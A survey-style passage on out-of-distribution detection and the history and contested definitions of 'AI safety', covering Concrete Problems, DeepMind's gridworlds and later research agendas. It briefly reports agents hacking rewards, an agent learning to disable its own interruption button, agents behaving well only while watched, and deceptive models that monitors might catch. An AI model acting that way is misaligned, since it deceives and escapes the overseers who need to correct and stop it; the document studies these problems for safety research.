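*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar failure in a test on scanned documents. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but memos were in both the model's training data and the examples used to define normal inputs for the detector. After Balachandran removed memos from training, the same detector reached 0.911 on them.

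Separate names also hide duplicate work. Salehi and colleagues point out that outlier exposure closely resembles both "background modeling" and semi-supervised anomaly detection, yet researchers in each area presented the idea as new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) applied older outlier-detection methods to common OOD benchmarks and reported that they outperformed the OOD detectors of the time.

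Some of the names have since merged. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, searched leading venues for papers using models trained on both images and text. By June 2024 they had found 13 on OOD detection and none on open-set recognition, whose harder tests OOD researchers had adopted. New names also keep appearing. *Novel Class Discovery* (Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) describes the task of sorting unlabelled examples into new classes. Researchers named it "novel category discovery" in 2020 and "novel class discovery" in 2021, and both names remain in use.

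### Is "out-of-distribution" well defined?

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise a standard definition that they call difference-in-distribution. In the version given in *Explanation Shift* (2023), new data are out-of-distribution (OOD) if their inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. If a warehouse robot is trained on equal numbers of day and night images but the split in use is 51 to 49, this definition counts the new data as OOD, although they contain nothing unfamiliar. The definition also applies only to whole collections of data, so it can't be used to tell whether a single image is OOD.

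Farquhar and Gal worry that researchers may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They distinguish four kinds of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and offer a template for stating which shifts a piece of work covers. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the same ambiguity in reinforcement learning, where "OOD" can mean that the starting states, the observations, the dynamics or the rewards have changed.

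Other papers have tried to improve the term's definition. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark, reserves it for data with arbitrarily small probability density under the training distribution. This definition resolves the 51–49 split but would still count the all-zero input as in-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) accepts a broad meaning and ties it to a system's operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers have to show that the system is safe. This is more useful to a warehouse owner, who can write down lighting levels and floor types, though somebody still has to turn those conditions into a test a machine can run. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no classification with degrees of shift. Its dataset has 64 sets of 5,000 generated images, sorted by their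 levels of semantic and covariate shift.

### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that a better definition would not fix the usual detectors. The softmax score measures whether a classifier is unsure which of its labels to give, and the Mahalanobis score measures whether an input has unusual features. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

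A classifier can be unsure about a photograph of a familiar kind because it has several objects in it. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs from ImageNet with images of new classes, confidence-based scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The researchers also tested 14 ImageNet models, setting each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

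Distance scores can fail when a network's features don't separate unfamiliar inputs from the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

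Among the remedies Li and colleagues considered, outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests for new classes. But it reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%, because the classifier had learned to give uncertain predictions for many inputs it should have recognised. Another remedy is to estimate the uncertainty in the model's weights. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, and with unlimited data it would vanish, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Detection improved with model size, but slowly. Even with the features of a very large model trained on internet-scale data, a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs could not fully separate them.

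Adding an "anything else" class is a natural fix, but it works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later. In one experiment, a classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The results of *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) fit this argument. The paper compared 56 differently trained versions of one network, using 21 detection methods. As accuracy on familiar images rose, average detection performance first improved and then got worse, so training a classifier to label images more accurately does not reliably make it better at detection.

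An imperfect detector can still be useful. On one set of text-summarisation tests, *AP-OOD* reports an average AUROC of 96% without training on any outliers, and it missed about 16% of the unfamiliar inputs at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Balachandran's memo test shows that a bad benchmark can also make a detector look much worse than it is. But even after correcting the test, Balachandran found that a simple classifier given the right labels could separate the two groups far better than any detector that had seen only familiar data. The model contained the information needed to separate them, but familiar data alone didn't show the detectors which information to use.

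*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* proposes detecting the model's errors instead. In its experiments, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on OOD tests did not reveal which was best at catching errors. Error detection is a better goal for a warehouse owner, since mislabelling a person is dangerous however familiar the picture. But it still has to work on inputs that nobody has collected, so it faces much of the same difficulty. Li and colleagues' argument does not make detectors useless, but it means that success on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence of success on another. In their tests, selecting the features that best exposed one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

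### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that performs very well on a benchmark may still be hard to use, because unfamiliar inputs can be even rarer than people were in the label-shift example. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 | 5 |
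| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct. To make half the alarms correct without missing more unfamiliar inputs, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

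The detector may still be worth having, depending on how much work or disruption each alarm causes. An unflagged input has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being unfamiliar, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. A hospital might gladly have a doctor look again at 5% of scans to get that reduction. A robot that checks ten images a second would average one false alarm every two seconds, and it would get very little done if it stopped for each one.

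### Models trained on most of the web

All of these methods assume that somebody can say what the training data contained, which is difficult for a large language model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) observes that the training text is so vast that researchers struggle to define what it leaves out, but says that in practice they can treat an input as OOD if it is irrelevant to the main task or far from normal. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) takes this practical approach. It trains a small auxiliary model on how a language model's internal activations change from layer to layer, and uses it to detect inputs outside a chosen domain.

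A general model can also supply what density scores lack, a rough idea of what other inputs look like. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a method that compares a pretrained language model with a copy fine-tuned on the familiar data:

score = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on warehouse orders and scores each input by its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the original. A typical order has log-probabilities of −40 and −60, so it scores +20. A short greeting has −10 and −9, so it scores −1. The fine-tuned model's log-probability alone would make the greeting look more familiar than the order, because short, common phrases are probable under any model. Subtracting the original model's log-probability corrects for this.

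For image models such as CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, researchers changed the definition of OOD so that it no longer depends on the training data. As Miyai and colleagues explain, the user supplies a list of class names, and an image is OOD if it belongs to none of them. With the list "cat, dog", a wolf is OOD even if CLIP's training data contained thousands of wolves. If the user adds "wolf" to the list, the wolf is no longer OOD, although the model hasn't changed. A drawing of a cat counts as in-distribution even if the training data contained nothing in that style. This kind of detection is useful for sorting pictures, but flagging an image as OOD is not evidence that the model can't handle it.

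## How these subfields came to be called AI safety

The researchers who developed safety filters, constrained learning and anomaly detectors mostly had particular machines in mind, such as cars, helicopters and medical scanners. They used the word "safe" freely, but the phrase "AI safety" was at first used mainly by a small group of people worried about machines more intelligent than humans. A few documents published between 2015 and 2021 extended the phrase to cover both groups' work.

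### Two vocabularies before 2015

Lamport's safety properties date from 1977. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe", a line that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) quote in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Weld and Etzioni, who worked mainly on classical planning programs, wanted researchers to formalise the science-fiction rule that a robot must not harm humans.

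In reinforcement learning, "safe exploration" was an established topic well before 2015, and Pecka and Svoboda published an overview of it in 2014. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) collects several early definitions. Hans and colleagues (2008) required the learner to achieve a minimum reward, and Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) required reversibility. These definitions apply whether the damage is minor, such as a scratched toy robot, or severe, such as a wrecked power station.

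People concerned about superintelligence used the word separately. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a new science of that name and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while repeatedly improving themselves. The University of Louisville credits him with coining the term in its article *Heading off catastrophe*, but it is his employer and so not a neutral source. In August 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies very advanced AI, also discussed safety engineering for artificial general intelligence (MIRI, 2014).

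A news item from January 2015 shows how separate the groups still were. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, reported that "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed a letter. The safety researchers it named were the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all known for their work on superintelligence.

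### The 2015 letter and its research priorities

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, held a meeting in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 that led to its open letter (2015), which has the same title as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's paper. The signatories ask for research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial", but the word "safety" does not appear in the text. The signatories included Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but also Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind.

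People soon applied the term "AI safety" to the letter anyway. Elon Musk said he had signed because "AI safety is important", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, and gave $10 million for research grants. The meeting was titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", but a page from October 2015 is headed *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*.

Russell and his co-authors set out the research called for in the letter. Besides economics, law and ethics, they describe four areas of computer science, each in both the short term and the long term.

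| Area | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: did I build the system right? | proving that a self-driving car meets formal requirements | verifying a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity: did I build the right system? | a robot vacuum, told to collect as much dirt as possible, that dumps the same dirt and collects it again | giving a very capable system values that nobody can write out in full |
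| Security | keeping hackers out | containing a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control | passing control between an automated car and a person | building a system that does not resist being switched off |

A control engineer would recognise most of the problems in the short-term column, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was already working on problems in the long-term one. The paper presents the two columns as stages of the same research, which is convincing in places. For example, the vacuum's flawed instruction and a superintelligence's flawed goal are both errors of specification. The connection is harder to make for verification. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a formal system powerful enough to reason about programs like itself can't simply prove that they are trustworthy, and work on cars doesn't remove that obstacle.

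Russell and colleagues argue that a non-negligible chance of superintelligence is enough to justify a modest investment, just as the small chance of a fire justifies home insurance.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley then used the label in the title of a machine learning paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They focus on accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems, and note that public discussions often refer to reducing accident risk as "AI safety". Their definition sets no minimum size of harm, so both a broken vase and human extinction could count as accidents, but it excludes deliberate misuse.

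"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If the designer gives the robot the wrong objective, it may cause negative side effects, such as knocking over a vase to clean faster. It may also hack its reward, for example by switching off its vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess.

Sometimes the designer can recognise good behaviour but can't practically check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object on the floor. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight. The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is right. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the robot try out mopping techniques without putting a wet mop in a socket. Distributional shift is the problem that arises when the robot moves from a factory to an office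 and uses cleaning materials that are far too harsh.

Safe exploration and distributional shift came from existing subfields. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems, and refer readers to García and Fernández's survey. For distributional shift they draw on anomaly detection, transfer learning and econometrics. They found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, and some of it came from people worried about superintelligence. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had written about "low impact" agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied "wireheading", in which a system takes over its own reward signal, and which reward hacking generalises.

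Amodei and colleagues also argued that the older methods might not scale. A learning helicopter can crash in only a few ways, so an engineer can program it to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. But an agent that runs a power grid or a rescue operation could fail in too many ways to list. Amodei and colleagues had a similar worry about methods that assume covariate shift. Nobody can test this assumption without labelled data from the new setting, so a system that relies on it may fail without anyone noticing.

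Adversarial attacks are not among the five problems. They appear near the end under "security", in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and fairness. Formal verification is not one of the five either. Amodei and colleagues praise the engineers who verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but say that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. So in 2016 the label covered only some of the subfields it covers now.

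"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed extreme risk only briefly. It said that talk of superintelligent agents could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that it was usually more productive to think about accidents in terms of practical problems. But it predicted that its five problems would matter more as AI grew more capable, and said that empirical work on current systems would probably help against both short-term and long-term risks.

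Some readers took *Concrete Problems* as a contribution to the debate it had tried to avoid. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), for example, defines AI safety as a field focused on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence and names *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark paper.

### The gridworlds and a second list of problems

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built gridworlds to test agents on problems of this kind. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each of theirs has a reward that the agent sees and a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer wants. An environment poses a robustness problem if the two are identical and a specification problem if they differ.

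In one specification problem, an agent in a warehouse takes a route to its goal through a corridor where, half the time, somebody stops it so that it won't collide with workers. The agent can avoid being stopped by making a detour to press a button that disables the stop. The reward favours pressing the button, but the hidden score does not. One of the two standard learning algorithms that the team tested learned to press it.

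The other specification problems are side effects, reward gaming (a new name for reward hacking) and the absent supervisor, in which an agent behaves well only while somebody is watching. Leike and colleagues link the absent supervisor problem to Bostrom's "treacherous turn". The robustness problems are safe exploration, distributional shift, adversaries and self-modification. "Adversaries" here means opponents who hide a reward where the agent is least likely to look, which is very different from an adversarial input such as a sticker on a box.

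The standard algorithms also did badly on robustness. In one test the agent had to cross a lake of lava by a bridge that had moved by one square since training. Reaching the goal was worth 50 points, but the two algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5. In another test, set on an island where water destroys the robot, both entered the water more than 100 times before they learned to reach the goal.

Leike and colleagues say they chose their problems with very powerful agents in mind, and they suggest that specification should have priority. They argue that an agent has an incentive to become more robust because doing so gains it reward, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. This is a good argument about agents that can learn from their failures, but it is less reassuring about the lava, where training had ended before the bridge moved, or about the island, where more than a hundred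 robots were lost before the agent learned.

The label also spread back to reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues list the gridworlds first among their benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, just ahead of Safety Gym. Yet only the island gridworld gives the agent the kind of constraint signal that most constrained methods need. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since presented the gridworlds to language models as text.

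John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later helped write a replacement for its list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The newer paper defines the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and divides it into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety uses machine learning to improve a system's surroundings, for example by finding security flaws in other software or helping governments forecast events. The table shows what happened to the older subfields.

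| Subfield | 2016 list | 2017 gridworlds | 2021 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | one of the five problems | a robustness problem | no heading of its own; a remark about constraints, under alignment |
| Distributional shift | one of the five problems | a robustness problem | "Black Swan and tail risk robustness" |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | part of distributional shift | no test of its own | "anomaly detection", under monitoring |
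| Adversarial attacks | a related topic, "security" | a robustness problem, in another sense | "adversarial robustness" |
| Formal verification | a related community | left out as hard to build on a grid | a remark about certifying robustness |

Hendrycks and colleagues renamed reward hacking "proxy gaming" and side effects "unintended consequences". They also added hidden backdoors and dangerous abilities that emerge as models grow. In the biggest change for the older subfields, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection got their own headings, while safe exploration, the most studied problem of 2016, nearly disappeared.

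Most of the paper's examples are familiar, such as odd stop signs, malware and stock-market crashes. An appendix ranks the problems' importance by how directly progress on them would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes". Anomaly detection gets three, the top mark, and adversarial robustness gets two.

### Was the broad label a strategy?

David Krueger, a researcher who has long worked on existential risk, believes the broadening was deliberate. In his account, people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and stretched it to include problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing, to make their own concern look more legitimate. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. The term then spread to researchers who were not particularly interested in extinction, and some of the original group promoted "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution.

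Krueger knew the people involved, and Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback. He and Andrew Critch put the narrower term, "existential safety", in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as preventing risks from AI that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse. Krueger is therefore well placed to explain why the term appeared, but his account of 2015 is one participant's interpretation of other people's motives.

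The documents suggest that his date is slightly off. Yampolskiy's proposal and the Cambridge news item show that people worried about superintelligence were already using the word "safety", though the 2015 letter did not use it. In 2015 and 2016, mainstream machine learning researchers began to use the term for ordinary accidents as well.

Some evidence supports this motive. Russell and colleagues complain that critics had called their agenda "anti-AI", so they clearly cared how other researchers saw it. A Future of Life Institute grant helped pay for Paul Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*. A paper that argues from stop signs in its main text and from permanent catastrophes in its appendix was written for at least two audiences.

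But Amodei and colleagues justified their approach differently, arguing that work on practical problems would be useful whatever the future risks turned out to be. If they believed this, the broad label accurately described what they were doing. Amodei later co-wrote Safety Gym, which suggests that the interest in constrained robots was more than a cover. Leike, Hendrycks and their colleagues were also open about their interest in advanced AI. On this evidence, Krueger is right about the effect of the broad label, but the motive remains unproven.

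### The label narrows

After ChatGPT made AI a public issue, the label "AI safety" at first became even broader. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) describes how it had come to include biased algorithms and the ethnic diversity of generated pictures. The new US AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair.

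Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that AI safety had always had a broad meaning and that Britain's AI Safety Institute, announced in autumn 2023, had tried to restrict it to technical questions about future advanced systems. By Albergotti's account, a small group concerned with catastrophe had used the term for most of the previous decade. The early documents fit his account of the phrase better than hers, but Nelson has a point about the work itself, since researchers had studied many kinds of safe systems without calling the work AI safety.

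The narrower usage has since become common in international documents, which focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has this restriction in its title. Bengio and colleagues also write about general-purpose AI, and they are concerned with robustness mainly because people try to bypass a model's safeguards. This concern is closer to research on adversarial attacks than to the problem of using a tumour classifier in a new hospital.

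*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combines proposals from an earlier edition of Bengio's report with research agendas from AI companies, government bodies and academics, and sorts them into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. It places robustness mostly under development, as one of several qualities a trustworthy system needs. Hendrycks and staff from the AI safety institutes of Japan and Korea contributed to the follow-up, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The British contributor came from the institute Nelson had criticised, by then renamed the AI Security Institute.

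## The case for treating them as one field

While official documents were narrowing the term "AI safety" to frontier models, several researchers argued that it should cover much more. They gave different reasons and did not all agree on what the field should include.

### Continuity with engineering

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) treats AI safety as ordinary technological safety applied to a new technology. Aircraft, medicines and the internet each prompted research on how to make them safe, and the resulting practices and rules may still be useful for AI. The paper reviews mostly peer-reviewed work and matches the main groups of topics to older disciplines. Safe reinforcement learning corresponds to control theory and systems engineering, research on classifiers that withstand noise to reliability engineering, and research on adversarial attacks to cybersecurity.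 Training agents in simulation also has a precedent in the flight simulator.

They also think the usual division between near-term and long-term problems is too simple. Adversarial robustness and corrigibility (a system letting people correct it or switch it off) both matter for systems in use now and for more capable ones later.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that tying AI safety to existential risk could do harm in three ways. An engineer who works on medical scanners and finds talk of extinction far-fetched may feel that she doesn't belong in the field. The public may think that AI safety is only about existential risk. And people who reject predictions of existential catastrophe may also resist the safety measures that come with them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call existential risk a significant area of research, but they want it to be one concern among many and hope that newcomers will help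 to demystify it.

The historical part of this argument is strong, since safety filters did come out of control theory. But two problems can resemble each other without having the same solution. The claim that talk of extinction does harm is vaguer. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call the harms "potential", and a review of published papers can't show how many people such talk has discouraged.

### A definition by aim

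Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers biased algorithms, lost privacy and misinformation as well as human extinction. It excludes work that is not mainly about harm, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over others, on justice for people whom an algorithm has already wronged, or on using AI to help people flourish.

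Many researchers would probably accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field often does not follow it. They distinguish the manifest concept, which people think they are using, from the operative concept, which governs what they do. Someone who says that AI safety is about preventing harm but rejects a study of biased lending from a safety workshop has a manifest concept that differs from their operative one.

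They use conceptual engineering, which asks what concept it would be best to have. That depends on what the concept is for, and they think it should both explain why typical research programmes in AI safety belong to the same field and help to reduce the harm that AI does. A definition can reduce harm only indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult.

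They use these purposes to reject two narrower definitions. One restricts AI safety to catastrophic harm from future systems. That definition explains the field badly, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models, using methods that do not depend on the size of the harm. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: its training text contained such things.

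They argue that the catastrophic definition would also make the field worse at reducing harm, because it would automatically give other harms a low priority. Anyone who experimented on a current model would have to add the premise that future models will be similar enough for the results to apply. Mostly, only researchers who already worry about catastrophe would add it, so two papers with similar experiments could be treated differently. Companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

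The other definition makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree that research on distributional shift and adversarial attacks fits this description. But the definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them.

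They compare three imaginary research communities to show that their own definition would reduce harm best. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The other two use the same ranking, but one considers only catastrophic harms and the other only engineering methods. The first community wins almost by construction, because having more options can't lead to a worse choice if the people choosing judge well. Real funders judge imperfectly, and some might do better with a narrower problem that they understand.

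The definition also has trouble with robustness papers written only to raise accuracy. Suppose a team trains a classifier to handle distorted photographs because it wants a higher benchmark score. Its paper doesn't count as AI safety, even if a hospital later uses the method and misses fewer tumours. The same experiments would count if the team had run them to prevent missed tumours.

This is awkward for Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who complain that the catastrophic definition treats similar experiments differently. Their own definition has a milder version of the problem, since it is much easier to care about missed tumours than to become convinced that AI may cause extinction. They could avoid it by counting any research that predictably reduces harm, whatever its author wanted. But better accuracy often reduces harm too, so much of ordinary machine learning would then count as AI safety.

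### Recruiting mainstream researchers

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors want a broad field because they think safety needs many more researchers early on. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. Competition can also lead companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. A large research community could make safety cheaper for companies and give regulators ready-made methods to require. People take the safety of bridges so much for granted that they don't ask for "safe bridges", and Hendrycks and his co-authors want the same to become true of machine learning.

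Mainstream researchers were more likely to join if they could work on concrete problems with measurable results. In the fifth post of the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks write that much of the academic audience for *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". This is good evidence, at least for this paper, of the sort of strategy that Krueger suspected behind the broad label.

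The post gives reasons that the paper mostly left out. In future, one AI system may pursue a goal that another network scores, much as a language model in RLHF is trained to score highly on a reward model. The system being scored then acts like an attacker, because it searches for outputs that get a high score without being good. If the scoring network is robust enough, cheating becomes harder than doing what people want. Woodside and Hendrycks favour research on images partly because attacks on images are already very strong, so they are a better stand-in for a powerful optimiser than the weaker attacks on text.

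They make a similar case for anomaly detection. A detector might flag a system that is gaming its objective, a malicious user with a new tactic, or a deceptive model that people would overlook. It could then alert someone or switch the system to a cautious fallback policy.

Woodside and Hendrycks also list objections. Most research on attacks uses particular kinds of change to images and neglects unforeseen attacks, and little of what researchers learn about images seems to help with text. An anomaly detector is useless if it raises the alarm only after the system has become unstoppable. These are serious problems for the strategy, because recruiting more people to work on robustness lowers extreme risk only if some of their work is relevant to that risk.

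Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) reply in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that it is simplistic to demand a direct link between each project and a particular disaster. Accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, including expensive safety features, operators who have learned to ignore alarms, and a poor safety culture. A good benchmark might therefore reduce risk by making concern about safety normal among AI developers. This argument is plausible but hard to test, since researchers could claim such an effect for almost any respectable safety paper.

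They do, however, require a method to improve safety by more than a general gain in capability would, because more capable models may be more dangerous. For example, image classifiers with higher accuracy also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a method that merely moves a model along this trend does not clearly make it safer.

We can apply the same test to robustness by comparing three papers. Suppose each extra percentage point of accuracy on normal photographs usually comes with an extra half point on distorted ones.

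| What the researchers wanted | Gain on normal photographs | Gain on distorted photographs | Aims to reduce harm? | Beats the trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher benchmark score | 4 points | 2 points | no | no |
| Fewer missed tumours | 4 points | 2 points | yes | no |
| A higher benchmark score | 0 points | 6 points | no | yes |

Only the second paper fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, while only the third does well on Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. An advantage of the test is that other people can check it without knowing what the researchers intended. But it doesn't define the field, and it could undervalue the second paper, whose method might still save lives.

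A later essay, *What just happened?*, describes the danger this limit was meant to avoid. It argues that a paradigm it calls "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading AGI companies push towards AGI in the name of safety, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

### Where the arguments conflict

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh expect AI safety to benefit from established engineering practice. Hendrycks and colleagues are more doubtful. They expect software safety methods to fall short for machine learning, just as methods for electromechanical hardware fell short for the new problems of software. Nobody wrote the rules that a network follows, and a short patch can't remove its errors. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, because Hendrycks and Mazeika also borrow general principles from engineering, such as using several layers of defence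 in case one fails.

They part from ordinary engineering over how much reliability is enough. If a system succeeds with probability p, they say that it has k "nines" of reliability, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% has one nine, and 99.99% has four. Hendrycks and Mazeika deny that the risk of an existential catastrophe, which can happen only once, ever becomes low enough to accept, as risks do in many other settings. If the chance of one is 1% a year, it will come after about 100 years on average. One more nine cuts the chance to 0.1% and extends the average to about 1,000 years, so improvements remain very valuable even when the system is already reliable.

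Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept this arithmetic, since preventing a larger harm does more good. But they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it is called. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also don't want people to see the field mainly in terms of existential risk. But for Hendrycks, reducing that risk is the main reason to recruit so widely.

They also disagree about what AI safety includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want it to include work on bias and privacy, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues "strongly support" research on fairness and privacy but treat it as a related area. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count training language models on human preferences as harm reduction. Hendrycks and Mazeika are wary of it because users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them can make it more capable in general.

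### Setting priorities in a wide field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use their definition to decide what belongs to the field, and expected harm reduction to decide what comes first. This is their answer to the objection that a field covering both biased loan decisions and human extinction seems to give funders no idea where to start. Some people also worry that catastrophic-risk research would lose out. Under this approach, it would lose its automatic priority but still come first if it did the most good, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it would not.

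The answer is logically sound, but it leaves the funder with the difficult task of comparing projects. Suppose one project will certainly prevent 50 deaths, and another will lower the probability of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the second prevents 8 deaths on average, so the first looks better. If the reduction is one in 100 million, the second prevents 80 on average and looks better. Nobody can estimate the probability of extinction that precisely, and counting future generations would change the result again. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no method for such comparisons and no figures to support their suspicion.

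Their practical proposals don't depend on settling the matter, because a funder could support all of them and still spend most of its money on preventing extinction. The proposals are for researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic harms to publish in the same venues, for AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and for safety funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophe.

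To help rank problems, Hendrycks and his co-authors rate each one for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress more work would bring). Adversarial robustness scores only one out of three for neglectedness because many people already study it, although robustness to unforeseen attacks is still fairly neglected. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that the ratings are rough and apply to the next researcher who joins, since neglected problems would become overcrowded if everybody followed the same advice. The ratings also depend on judgement. Woodside and Hendrycks, for example, gave adversarial robustness the top mark for importance, one point higher than in the academic paper.

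## The case for separate names

People can rank projects by expected harm only if they can tell what each project is about, and two groups of critics complain that the name "AI safety" makes this harder. Some catastrophic-risk researchers think work on ordinary accidents has diluted the name. Some safety engineers think AI researchers, especially those who worry about catastrophe, have changed the established meaning of "safety".

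### The fear of dilution

A reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, counted 34 places where the paper *Safe Policy Learning from Observations* applies "safe" or "safety" to machine learning systems, and still had no clear idea what the words meant. The paper's introduction describes "safe policy learning" as an ambiguous term, because safety can be absolute, as in a worst-case criterion, or relative to a baseline policy. In the relative sense, a policy is safe if it does no worse than the one it would replace. If a warehouse robot delivers 60 totes an hour under its old policy, a new policy that reliably delivers at least 60 is safe in this sense, even if the robot knocks people over under both.

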